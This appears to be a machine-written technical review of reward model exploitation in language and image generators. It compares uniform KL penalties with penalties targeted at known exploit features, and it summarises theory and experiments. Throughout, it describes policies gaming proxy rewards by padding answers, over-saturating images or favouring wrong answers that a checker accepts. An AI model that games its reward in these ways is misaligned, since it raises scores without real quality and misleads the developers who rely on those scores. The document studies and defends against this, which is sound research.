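# Targeted versus Uniform Penalties against Reward Model Exploitation in Generative Models

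## Reward models, their exploitation and the KL penalty

Developers usually build text and image generators in two stages. The model first learns to imitate a large collection of text or pictures, and is then fine-tuned, which is meant to bring its outputs closer to what people want. Much of this fine-tuning relies on a reward model, a separate network that takes a request and an output and returns a single number estimating how good the output is. Because the number is only an estimate, a generator trained hard enough to raise it tends to find outputs that score higher but are no better, and sometimes plainly worse. The standard defence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which penalizes every departure from the model as it was before fine-tuning. An alternative is to penalize only the kinds of departure already known to cause problems.

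### Training a reward model

Most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one, so developers collect comparisons. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of an online course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other ends vaguely, with light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the better answer, and developers add the labelled pair to a dataset.

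The reward model is commonly a language model with one extra layer, which turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a score r(x, y) for prompt x and output y. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

An answer that scores one point higher than the other therefore has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change this loss, because it depends only on the differences between scores.

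Reward models for images work similarly. HPS (Human Preference Score), used in many image experiments, starts from CLIP, a network that maps images and captions to vectors in a shared space. The developers of HPS tuned CLIP on human preferences, and the score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*). In both media, reducing human preferences to a single number loses a lot of information. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward model as a lossy compression of human values that keeps easily measured traits, such as an authoritative tone, but loses subtler ones.

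### Fine-tuning against the score

The model being fine-tuned is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing actions. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over outputs. In each training step, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Many of the experiments on this subject use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers receive rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update then raises the probability of the last answer and lowers that of the first, with a clip that removes the incentive to move either probability very far at once. GRPO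 uses less memory than older methods such as PPO because it doesn't train a second network to predict the expected reward.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action. Diffusion models start with pure noise and remove a little of it at each of a few dozen steps. Each step counts as an action, based on the prompt and the partly denoised picture, and the reward arrives only after the last step. Flow matching models work similarly, but their steps are deterministic. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds random noise to each step, so that the policy can sample from a range of next pictures and reinforcement learning can compare the results.

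### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The true reward is what the designers want, and no training run can measure it directly. Exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter criterion, under which a proxy is hackable if some policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the model did before fine-tuning. The looser definition is more useful in practice because it also covers a model whose scores rise while its answers get no better.

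Padded answers are the classic case in text. People tend to prefer longer answers because they seem more thorough, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of the same course, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the supervised starting model. However, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* that extra tokens may carry useful reasoning and detail as well as redundancy, so an indiscriminate penalty on length can remove good content along with the padding.

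A glossy look is the familiar symptom of reward model exploitation in images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, on HPS alone. HPS and a separate aesthetics score rose, but measures of whether the picture matched the request fell, and the images became over-saturated and unrealistic. They also assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible defects. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. Chen and colleagues show an oily, over-rendered picture, made for a prompt that asked for minimalism, that HPS rated well and a human rated badly. The reward model's score fell when they added "realistic" to its prompt, which suggests that the error lies along a direction one can find and correct.

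Reward model exploitation often begins only after a period of real improvement. Human raters cost too much to consult throughout a training run, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, then trained policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose, flattened and then fell.

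### The KL penalty

To keep the policy away from the region where the proxy fails, developers hold it near a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reward fine-tuning and sometimes a later snapshot. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model. Training then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own outputs, and the weight β sets how much departure costs. For a given prompt the KL divergence is

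KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

summed over all possible outputs. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one plain and one padded. The reference model gives the plain answer 80% of the time, and the policy has moved to 50%. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows without limit if the policy keeps putting weight on an answer that the reference model almost never gives. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping the two models in the example gives 0.19.

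Summing over every possible essay is infeasible, so the training code averages the log-ratio over sampled outputs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method for text, which spreads the penalty over the tokens and adds the reward model's score at the end. For flow models, Liu and colleagues derive an exact expression for the KL divergence at each denoising step. It is the squared distance between the two models' mean predictions for the next picture, divided by twice the variance of the added noise.

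The objective has a known solution. For each prompt the best policy is

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, goes through it. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π⋆.

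If the padded answer scores one point higher than the other answer, the optimal policy pads 40% of the time at β = 1, up from 20%. It pads 65% of the time at β = 0.5 and 93% at β = 0.25. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the extra point was deserved, so the penalty holds back a real improvement exactly as much as an error. More generally, two outputs with equal reference probability and equal proxy reward get equal probability under π⋆, however different their true worth, and this limits what any choice of β can prevent. A penalty that ignores which features of the output are changing, as this one does, is a uniform penalty.

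The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. The same β can therefore constrain the policy tightly with one reward model and loosely with another.

According to Lambert, several 2026 recipes for training tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the KL penalty. In a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert helped develop, a small KL term made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0. Rewards for such agents often come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. The case for restraining optimization remains strongest when the target is a learned score.

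### Feature directions and drift

Penalizing some changes and not others requires a way to specify them. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as a function φ(x, y) that assigns a number to each prompt and response. Examples include length, expressed confidence and colour saturation. A feature can also be internal to the model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measure a concept by projecting a network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at a given layer, onto a fixed vector. One way to get such a vector is to average the activations on examples with the concept and subtract the average on examples without it. Below, "feature direction" means either a measurable property of outputs or a direction inside a model along which outputs can shift.

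Drift is the change in a feature's average from the reference model's outputs to the policy's:

drift(φ) = E_π[φ] − E_π₀[φ]

If the plain answer in the earlier example is 100 words long and the padded one is 300, the reference model averages 140 words and the policy 200, a drift of 60 words. Lamparth and colleagues instead use "drift" to mean the difference between two fine-tuned policies, one trained with a correction and one without. Drift doesn't prove exploitation, since the answers may have needed to be longer.

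### Four things called "targeted"

Researchers apply the word to at least four different restraints, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

The most literal targeted penalty is a drift penalty, which subtracts from the reward a term that grows with the drift of chosen features, say λ · drift(φ)², and leaves the policy free to change in every other respect. Few published methods do quite this. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) comes close by penalizing distance from the average features of the supervised model's answers, but it does so over a whole vector of features, not a chosen few. Fel and colleagues also describe a penalty on "expression", which depends on how strongly a concept detector responds to what the policy generates, without comparing that response to the reference model's average.

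Reward editing changes the score itself. The standard form, which Lamparth and colleagues analyse, uses linear regression to estimate how much the proxy reward depends on a feature and subtracts that contribution, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y) − g · φ(x, y). *IR³* (2026) splits the reward into a clean part and a "hacking" part, then either subtracts the hacking part or caps its average. Chen and colleagues also change the score, by learning a direction in the space of prompt vectors and shifting each prompt along it before HPS computes its score.

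A penalty proportional to drift, λ · (E_π[φ] − E_π₀[φ]), has the same effect as subtracting λ · φ from every output's reward, because training cannot change the average over the reference model. The two approaches differ when the drift penalty is nonlinear. A squared penalty is small near the reference average and grows with movement in either direction, whereas a constant penalty per word, if set too high, makes answers shorter than they were before training.

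He and colleagues apply the ordinary KL penalty to only some of the pictures in each batch. They compare each picture's ranking in the batch under the reward used in training with its average ranking under two other reward models. They then penalize the pictures whose ranking is most suspiciously high, about a tenth of the batch. The penalty therefore targets particular pictures but, as before, does not distinguish between their features.

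The last group of methods constrains the model's internals. Fel and colleagues penalize "reliance", which is how much an output would change if a concept inside the network changed. Under this penalty, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender as long as its score does not depend on it. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the weight updates instead. They train briefly on clean data, find the few directions in which the weights mostly moved, and afterwards keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. Because this method specifies which updates are allowed, it needs no list of exploits, but it also blocks any useful change that the clean data did not call for.

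People usually ask why a drift penalty should restrain every change in a model's behavior when only one feature, such as length or superficial polish, goes wrong. Most experiments test reward editing, selective KL penalties or internal constraints, so some of their evidence on this question is indirect. The open question is which kind of restraint preserves more true reward, and under what conditions. The answer probably depends on how completely the designers know the exploitable features, how much useful information those features carry, and whether exploitation moves to a feature that nobody penalized. Experimenters cannot measure true reward, so they compare policies on held-out metrics, which are quality measures not used in training. These comparisons are most informative when both policies have reached the same proxy reward or the same KL divergence, because a method that only slows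 training will also look safe after a fixed number of steps.

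## Theory: what a uniform KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The optimal policy under a KL penalty, π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, contains a constant Z that nobody can compute for a real generator. Comparing two outputs for the same prompt gets rid of it. Dividing one probability by the other gives

π⋆(y₁) / π⋆(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

He and colleagues state this ratio for image generators, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives it for generative models in general. The first factor is how much more likely one output is than the other under the reference model, and the second depends on the difference in their proxy rewards, so neither factor includes the true reward.

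### How a proxy error reaches the policy

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce either output. The first factor is then 1, and the proxy reward alone decides between them. If r is the sum of the true reward v and an error e, the ratio becomes

exp((v(y₁) − v(y₂)) / β) · exp((e(y₁) − e(y₂)) / β)

so β divides the real difference and the error alike. Take a natural-looking picture and an over-saturated version of it, equally likely under the reference model. The over-saturated one is worse by 0.2 points of true reward, but the proxy scores it 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy produces it 2.7 times as often as the natural one, and at β = 1 it still does so 1.1 times as often. A larger β brings the odds closer to even, but no value of β puts the better picture ahead. GX-Chen and colleagues work out the same gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common,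 and the higher-scoring output comes out more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

The penalty does better when the reference model seldom produces the exploit. Setting the ratio to 1 and solving for β gives the value at which a rare, high-scoring output y₂ catches up with a common one, y₁:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π₀(y₁) − log π₀(y₂))

If an exploit is a thousand times rarer than an honest answer under the reference model and scores one point higher, the optimal policy produces the two equally often at β = 0.145. A larger β keeps the honest answer more likely, but it would suppress a real improvement with the same rarity and score just as much. He et al. conclude that only samples with a spurious proxy reward need regularization. This follows from the formula, but acting on it requires a way to recognize those samples.

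### When errors are heavy-tailed

Rarity is also poor protection if the rare output's score is high enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good one once it becomes a target.) They treat the proxy reward as true reward plus an error and ask how the values are spread over the reference model's outputs. Let F̄(x) be the probability that such an output has a value above x. The distribution is heavy-tailed if

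exp(s·x) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are an example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Their first theorem says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target M and any ε > 0, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof builds the policy. Choose a high threshold t, take every output that scores above it, and raise their combined probability to c/t for some constant c, leaving their proportions to one another unchanged. Scale everything else down to make room. Each boosted output scores more than t, so for large t the average rises by roughly c or more. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

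(c/t) · log((c/t) / F̄(t))

With a heavy tail, −log F̄(t) grows more slowly than t, so this cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose scores start at 1 and F̄(t) = 1/t³, and let c = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy raises the share of outputs scoring above the threshold from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is 0.15. With a threshold of a million, the average score again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With an exponential tail, F̄(t) = exp(−t), the same construction raises the average score by about 10 with a divergence of about 10 at any threshold. The smallest divergence any policy can have with that gain is 7.6.

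A second theorem shows that if the true reward is light-tailed under the reference model, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in its average. Together, the two theorems imply that when the errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with true reward no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where any reweighting of whole texts can be carried out one token at a time.

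With light-tailed errors, however, a bounded KL divergence implies a bounded proxy reward. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero, so a weaker penalty is better.

This result depends largely on the error being independent of true reward, though. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero except for mediocre outputs, those with true reward between −1 and 1, where it follows a wider normal distribution. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet as outputs are chosen for ever higher proxy reward, their average true reward returns to its starting value of zero, because the highest scores belong to mediocre outputs with large errors.

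Kwa and colleagues used a real, open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked close to normally distributed. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, for a gain of less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails, but they are probably not why true reward rose and then fell in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Kwa and colleagues conjecture that the cause is dependence between error and true reward, since outputs with a large error may activate features in the reward model that are bad by the true standard. If they are right, the damage is tied to particular features, which is the condition for a targeted penalty to work.

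Developers can rule out the catastrophic case by clipping the proxy reward to a fixed range. But when extreme values are real, clipping erases the differences between them. For example, a trading agent gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fall below the range.

### Why the optimum lacks variety

A policy can also fail by producing nearly the same output every time, which researchers call mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute this to the objective rather than the optimizer, which is usually blamed. They argue that the policy that maximizes the objective often has little variety, so even perfect training can end in collapse.

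They give two reasons, both of which follow from the probability ratio. When β is small, slight differences in score produce very large differences in probability, so the optimal policy produces almost only a single top-scoring kind of output. When scores are equal, as they are for all correct answers to a mathematics problem under a pass-or-fail reward, the second factor is 1 and the optimal policy keeps the reference model's proportions. If the reference model writes one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, however low β is.

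GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the model favored before training. The optimum would have kept the original proportions, so the training process itself must have contributed to the collapse.

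Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum is varied. It sets a threshold τ for a good output and picks as an anchor z the good output that the reference model finds most likely. Every output y with a score of at least τ then receives

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

in place of its own score. Substituting this into the optimum, π₀(y) cancels, and every good output ends up with the same probability. Outputs below the threshold keep their scores.

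On open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO scored 1.32 on a reward model not used in training, MARA scored 1.45, and a variant of MARA that measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction scored 1.60. The standard errors were about 0.1, so only the variant is clearly ahead of GRPO. MARA's responses contained more distinct kinds of answer, but a measure of how much they differed in meaning did not improve.

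The formula stops the policy from concentrating on the single output with the highest proxy reward, which may well be the one with the largest error. But it treats every output with a proxy reward above τ as good, so an exploit that scores above τ becomes as likely as any legitimate answer. A KL penalty normally keeps an exploit unlikely if the reference model rarely produces it, but that protection is lost here because π₀(y) cancels out.

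Others explain the collapse differently. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute it to the direction in which training measures the policy's distance from the optimum, which leads the policy to settle on some likely regions and neglect the rest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and treats the KL penalty as merely opposing that pressure. GX-Chen and colleagues reply to the first explanation that a sufficiently flexible model can match a varied optimum with either direction. The second explanation conflicts with their account less than it seems to, since in both the reward term concentrates the policy and the KL term limits that concentration.

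### Returning to the base model's mix of answers

Suppose an automatic checker that gives pass-or-fail rewards accepts the right answer to a question and also, by mistake, one wrong answer. Both answers earn the same proxy reward, so by the rule about equal scores, the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe the optimum as a filter that raises the total probability of accepted answers without changing their relative proportions.

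Li and colleagues then tested how far actual training departs from this, using a model small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with all 100 two-digit strings as possible answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and a designated wrong string. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong string while keeping the number of mistakes per problem fixed.

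All the problems use the same weights, so training on one changes the answers to the others. Training on a problem whose checker accepts a wrong string raises that string's probability on every problem, while training on problems whose checkers reject it lowers it. When each wrong string was accepted on only one problem, the decreases outweighed the increase, and errors fell from about 13% of accepted answers to about 2.5%, with no KL penalty and no information about which answers were correct. When all 64 problems accepted the same string, training on the other problems no longer lowered its probability. The average error share ended slightly above its starting value, with wide variation between runs, and under sampled GRPO it rose by 66 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on how many problems shared the string.

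A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the filter. In the case where each string was accepted once, raising β to 0.3 returned the error share to its original level and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. An error share of 13% would by itself allow an accuracy of about 0.87, so roughly five of the sixteen points lost must be answers that the checker rejected, because the stronger penalty also slowed ordinary learning. Accuracy was still well above the model's initial 0.441.

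Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the base model's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. Their simulation differs greatly from a commercial language model. Supervised training planted the wrong strings in the base model, and a shared error was one identical string, whereas in a real model it would be a shared habit such as padding. Whether the penalty helped or hurt also depended on the learning rate. The simulation is still a sufficient counterexample to the idea that staying close to the reference model is always the safe choice.

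### The case for restraining everything

The best argument for a uniform penalty is that nobody has to know what the exploit is. Let H be any set of outputs, and write p(H) for the probability that the policy produces one of them and p₀(H) for the reference model's probability. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply a standard result, Pinsker's inequality:

|p(H) − p₀(H)| ≤ √(KL(π ‖ π₀) / 2)

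H may be the set of padded answers or the set of answers that use a trick no one has discovered yet. The same limit applies to the drift of any feature measured on a scale from 0 to 1. At a KL divergence of 0.02, no such feature can drift by more than 0.1, so an exploit that appears in 1% of the reference model's outputs can appear in at most 11% of the trained model's outputs. This is compatible with the heavy-tailed result, in which the exploit stays rare but has an effect because its scores are enormous.

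A uniform KL penalty guarantees little at practical settings. Moya and colleagues show that, for pass-or-fail rewards and idealized training that starts from the reference model, the KL divergence stays below (1 − p)/β, where p is the initial pass rate and β is the penalty weight. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this limit is 5, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on total variation distance when the divergence is above 2. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.02 would require β = 25. Actual divergences may be much smaller than the limit, so developers do better to measure them than to rely on β.

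Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtain a bound on true reward itself. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, ρ, over what the reference policy does. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under that policy,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the policy's average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1. One can see why by splitting the proxy into a part proportional to true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder may follow any feature at all, known or unknown, but its average can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. Subtracting that worst case leaves the bound. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If the same proxy gain took χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

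The theorem does not hold for the KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of π/π₀ and so penalizes too weakly the outputs that the reference model almost never produces. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 has a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the penalties in RLHF, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, the KL policy scored 16.81 and the chi-squared policy 16.94. That difference is smaller than the spread of the KL runs, so the experiment supports using some uniform penalty much more strongly than it supports choosing chi-squared over KL.

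A uniform penalty cannot favor correct outputs over exploits that earn the same proxy reward. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two worlds with the same model and the same checker, where the accepted answers that are correct in one world are the exploits in the other. Training uses identical data and makes identical updates in both. An update that makes exploits rarer in the first world therefore makes correct answers rarer in the second, so no method that relies on the checker alone can guarantee fewer exploits without sacrificing correct answers. Adding a KL penalty does not change this result, because the penalty is also identical in both worlds. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL regularization as "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the proxy.

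Avoiding the swap requires outside information about correctness. Moya and colleagues get it from audits, in which someone checks a sample of accepted answers. A targeted penalty adds the same kind of information if it uses a reliable list of features that raise the score without raising quality.

### Where real training departs from the proofs

Most of these results describe the optimum, which training rarely reaches. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) demonstrates this with two procedures that have the same optimum. The first trains with weight β, makes the result the new reference model, and repeats the process k times. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another exp(r/β), so the final optimum is the same as that of the second procedure, a single run with weight β/k. In the experiments, proxy rewards were roughly similar, but the runs that reset the reference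 model had significantly higher true reward. Analyzing the optimum cannot explain this difference in exploitation.

The formula also assumes that the policy can be any distribution. Real networks can't represent every distribution, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this matters most when β is small. Among the policies a network can represent, a small β favors the one with the highest pass rate, even if it has collapsed onto a few answers and is far from the reference model.

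For image generators, the usual penalty compares the two models at each denoising step. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) points out that this penalizes changes in the path from noise to image even if the distribution of finished images stays the same. The penalty is therefore only indirectly related to the KL divergence in the theorems.

The heavy-tailed theorem has a different limitation. It proves that a bad policy exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow large in practice. They also note that a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards can only approximate a heavy tail.

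The swap argument is much harder to avoid because it does not depend on reaching an optimum or on how flexible the network is. It applies from the start of training, so a better optimizer would not help. But it only rules out a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of checker mistakes. In Li and colleagues' simulation, training with no penalty and no audits removed most of the accepted errors because the mistakes happened to be scattered across problems.

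## Theory: what changes when only known exploit directions are penalized

The benefit of penalizing a list of known exploits depends on how the listed features relate to quality and to unlisted exploits. A small model in which every feature is normally distributed makes this precise.

### Drift in a linear model

Describe each output by a vector of feature values φ. Suppose that over the reference model's outputs these values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, whose entries give the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Suppose also that the proxy reward is linear, a·φ, so that the vector a holds the reward per unit of each feature. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference density by exp(a·φ/β):

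π⋆(φ) ∝ exp(−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + a·φ/β)

Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution, with the same covariance and the mean

m = Σa/β

The features started with mean 0, so m is their drift. Lamparth and colleagues use the same closed form to study edited rewards. The KL divergence of this policy from the reference model is ½ mᵀΣ⁻¹m.

Doubling β halves every component of m, both useful and harmful, so their ratio stays the same. If the true reward is also linear, w·φ, it changes by wᵀΣa/β, whose sign does not depend on β. Tuning β can therefore shrink a gain or a loss in true reward, but it cannot turn a loss into a gain.

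Now add a penalty on drift along one direction u, (λ/2)(u·m)². Among all distributions with mean m, the one closest to the reference model in KL divergence is the reference distribution shifted to m, so it is enough to find the best mean:

maximize a·m − (β/2) mᵀΣ⁻¹m − (λ/2)(u·m)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = (βΣ⁻¹ + λuuᵀ)⁻¹ a

The new term penalizes movement only along u, and the drift in that direction, uᵀΣa / (β + λuᵀΣu), falls toward zero as λ grows. The penalty also affects features correlated with u, because moving them separately from u requires extra KL divergence.

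### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Let q be quality, e a known exploit such as padding, and f a second exploit such as unwarranted confidence, each with unit variance. Caveats make an answer longer and less confident, so e and f correlate at −0.5. Quality correlates with neither. The proxy rewards all three equally, with a = (1, 1, 1), and β = 1.

With the KL penalty alone, quality (q) drifts by 1, and the two exploits, padding (e) and confidence, drift by 0.5 each. The exploits drift less than quality because each one's drift reduces the other's. A very strong penalty on padding changes the drifts in quality, padding and confidence to (1, 0, 0.75). Confidence rises further because padding no longer limits it. A moderate penalty, λ = 1, has a smaller effect of the same kind, giving (1, 0.25, 0.625).

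| Restraint | q | e | f | KL | True reward q − e | True reward q − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KL and strict penalty on e, β = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.25 |
| KL and strict penalty on e, β = 0.935 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| e deleted from the proxy, β = 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

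The strict penalty also lowers the KL divergence from 1 to 0.875. Restoring it to 1 for a matched comparison requires a slightly smaller β, which brings the drift in f to 0.80.

If only padding is harmful, so that the true reward is q − e, the targeted penalty raises the gain from 0.5 to 1. Increasing the KL penalty from β = 1 to β = 2 instead cuts the gain to 0.25. If only unwarranted confidence is harmful, the same targeted penalty lowers the gain from 0.5 to 0.25, because exploitation moves to a feature that the penalty does not cover. Lamparth and colleagues observed this relocation between length and confidence in a real training run.

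Deleting e from the proxy has a stronger side effect. Padding falls below its starting level, confidence drifts by a full unit, and the true reward q − f does not improve. When padding is the only harm, deletion has the highest score in the table, 1.5, only because the linear true reward keeps rising as answers get shorter, whereas real answers eventually become too short.

### Drift penalties and edited rewards

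A squared drift penalty and an edited reward look like different tools, but their optimal policies have the same form. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, fine-tuned generators so that chosen features had chosen averages. Their objective is the squared distance between each average and its target, plus a KL penalty, with no proxy reward. They show that the optimum is the starting model reweighted by the exponential of a linear function of the features. With a proxy reward added, the same reasoning makes the optimum under a drift penalty equal to the optimum for the edited reward

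r(φ) − s · (u·φ), with s = λ(u·m)

In the worked example, the strict penalty on e has s = 0.5 and lowers the proxy's reward for padding from 1 to 0.5. The remaining 0.5 exactly offsets the downward pull on padding from the reward for confidence. Deletion overshoots because it subtracts the full 1, leaving nothing to offset that pull.

The practical difference is how the two methods set s. A typical edited reward uses a regression to fix s before training, whereas the drift penalty adjusts s during training, based on the policy's own outputs.

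Smith and colleagues compared the two routes in simulations. Their version of reward editing, which estimates all the coefficients beforehand from samples of the starting model, failed with more than about 30 features, while the squared penalty worked with up to a thousand. However, squaring the average of a batch overstates the squared drift by the feature's variance divided by the batch size. With 16 outputs and unit variance, a feature that has not moved would show a squared drift of 0.06 on average. Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess.

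Editing the reward also changes its scale, and with it the effective strength of the KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues give a case in which deleting a feature makes the reward vary more, because that feature had been cancelling part of the others. Training on the edited reward then moves the policy further at the same β. They suggest rescaling the edited reward to match the spread of the original, so that any remaining change in the other features comes from the edit itself.

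### When targeting raises the true reward

In the linear model, a strict penalty along u changes the true reward w·φ by

change = −(uᵀΣa)(uᵀΣw) / (β · uᵀΣu)

Here uᵀΣa is the covariance between the penalized feature and the proxy reward over the reference model's outputs, and uᵀΣw is the feature's covariance with the true reward. If optimizing the proxy increases the feature, targeting helps exactly when outputs with more of the feature tend to have lower true reward, once the effects of correlated features are included. This result depends on several conditions.

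A targeted penalty works only if its designers have identified the right direction. Suppose padding is the only harm, but the padding detector responds equally to quality, so u points halfway between q and e. A strict penalty then gives drifts of (0.25, −0.25, 0.875). The true reward q − e rises by 0.5, the same as with no targeted penalty, because the quality lost cancels the padding avoided. The right direction is hard to identify. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) reduce a model's reliance on spurious features by training it on pairs of answers labeled as equally good. Calculating which pairs would help most requires knowing the spurious features, and they note that these are often unknown.

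For the penalty to help, the feature must also lower the true reward. If the true reward were q alone, removing padding would leave the true reward at 1 in the example, and the penalty would bring no benefit to offset the extra drift in f.

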